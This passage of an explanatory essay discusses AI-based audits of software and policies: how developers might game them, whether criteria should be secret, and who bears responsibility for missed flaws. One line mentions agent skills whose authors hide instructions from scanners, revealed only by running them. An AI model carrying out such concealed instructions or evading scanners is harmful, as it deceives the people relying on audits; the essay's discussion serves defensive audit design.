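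Nobody appears to have measured how often developers word policies carefully to game an AI audit. One study looked for a similar problem at a company that set a target for the number of code changes, which engineers could have gamed by splitting their work into smaller pieces. It found no sign of this, and the typical change actually became larger. A target therefore does not always lead to gaming, but colleagues can also notice split-up code changes more easily than careful wording in a policy.

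An auditor could publish its criteria but vary the models and prompts, and have people read a sample of the documents that pass. Keeping the criteria secret would make the audit harder to game, but it would be unfair to companies that are trying to comply. The best protection is to compare a company's documents with what it does, just as running an agent skill can reveal instructions that its author hid from scanners.

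### Who is responsible for a missed flaw

A scanner cannot be held responsible for a flaw it misses, so people or companies must be. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. The case suggests that a company cannot avoid responsibility for its product by blaming the AI, though it concerned a chatbot's statements to the public, not an audit.

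A developer that releases unsafe software should remain responsible for it even if a scanner found nothing wrong. An outside auditor should be responsible for the checks it agreed to carry out, and a scanner's vendor for any accuracy figures it advertised. Otherwise the developer could blame the auditor, the auditor could blame the vendor, and the vendor could cite a contract with no guarantees.

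Assigning responsibility in this way requires a record of each audit that lists the version of the code or document, the model and its instructions, what the scanner did not examine, and who dismissed which findings. Without this record, nobody can tell whether the scanner missed a flaw, was never given the relevant file, or reported the flaw to someone who ignored it.
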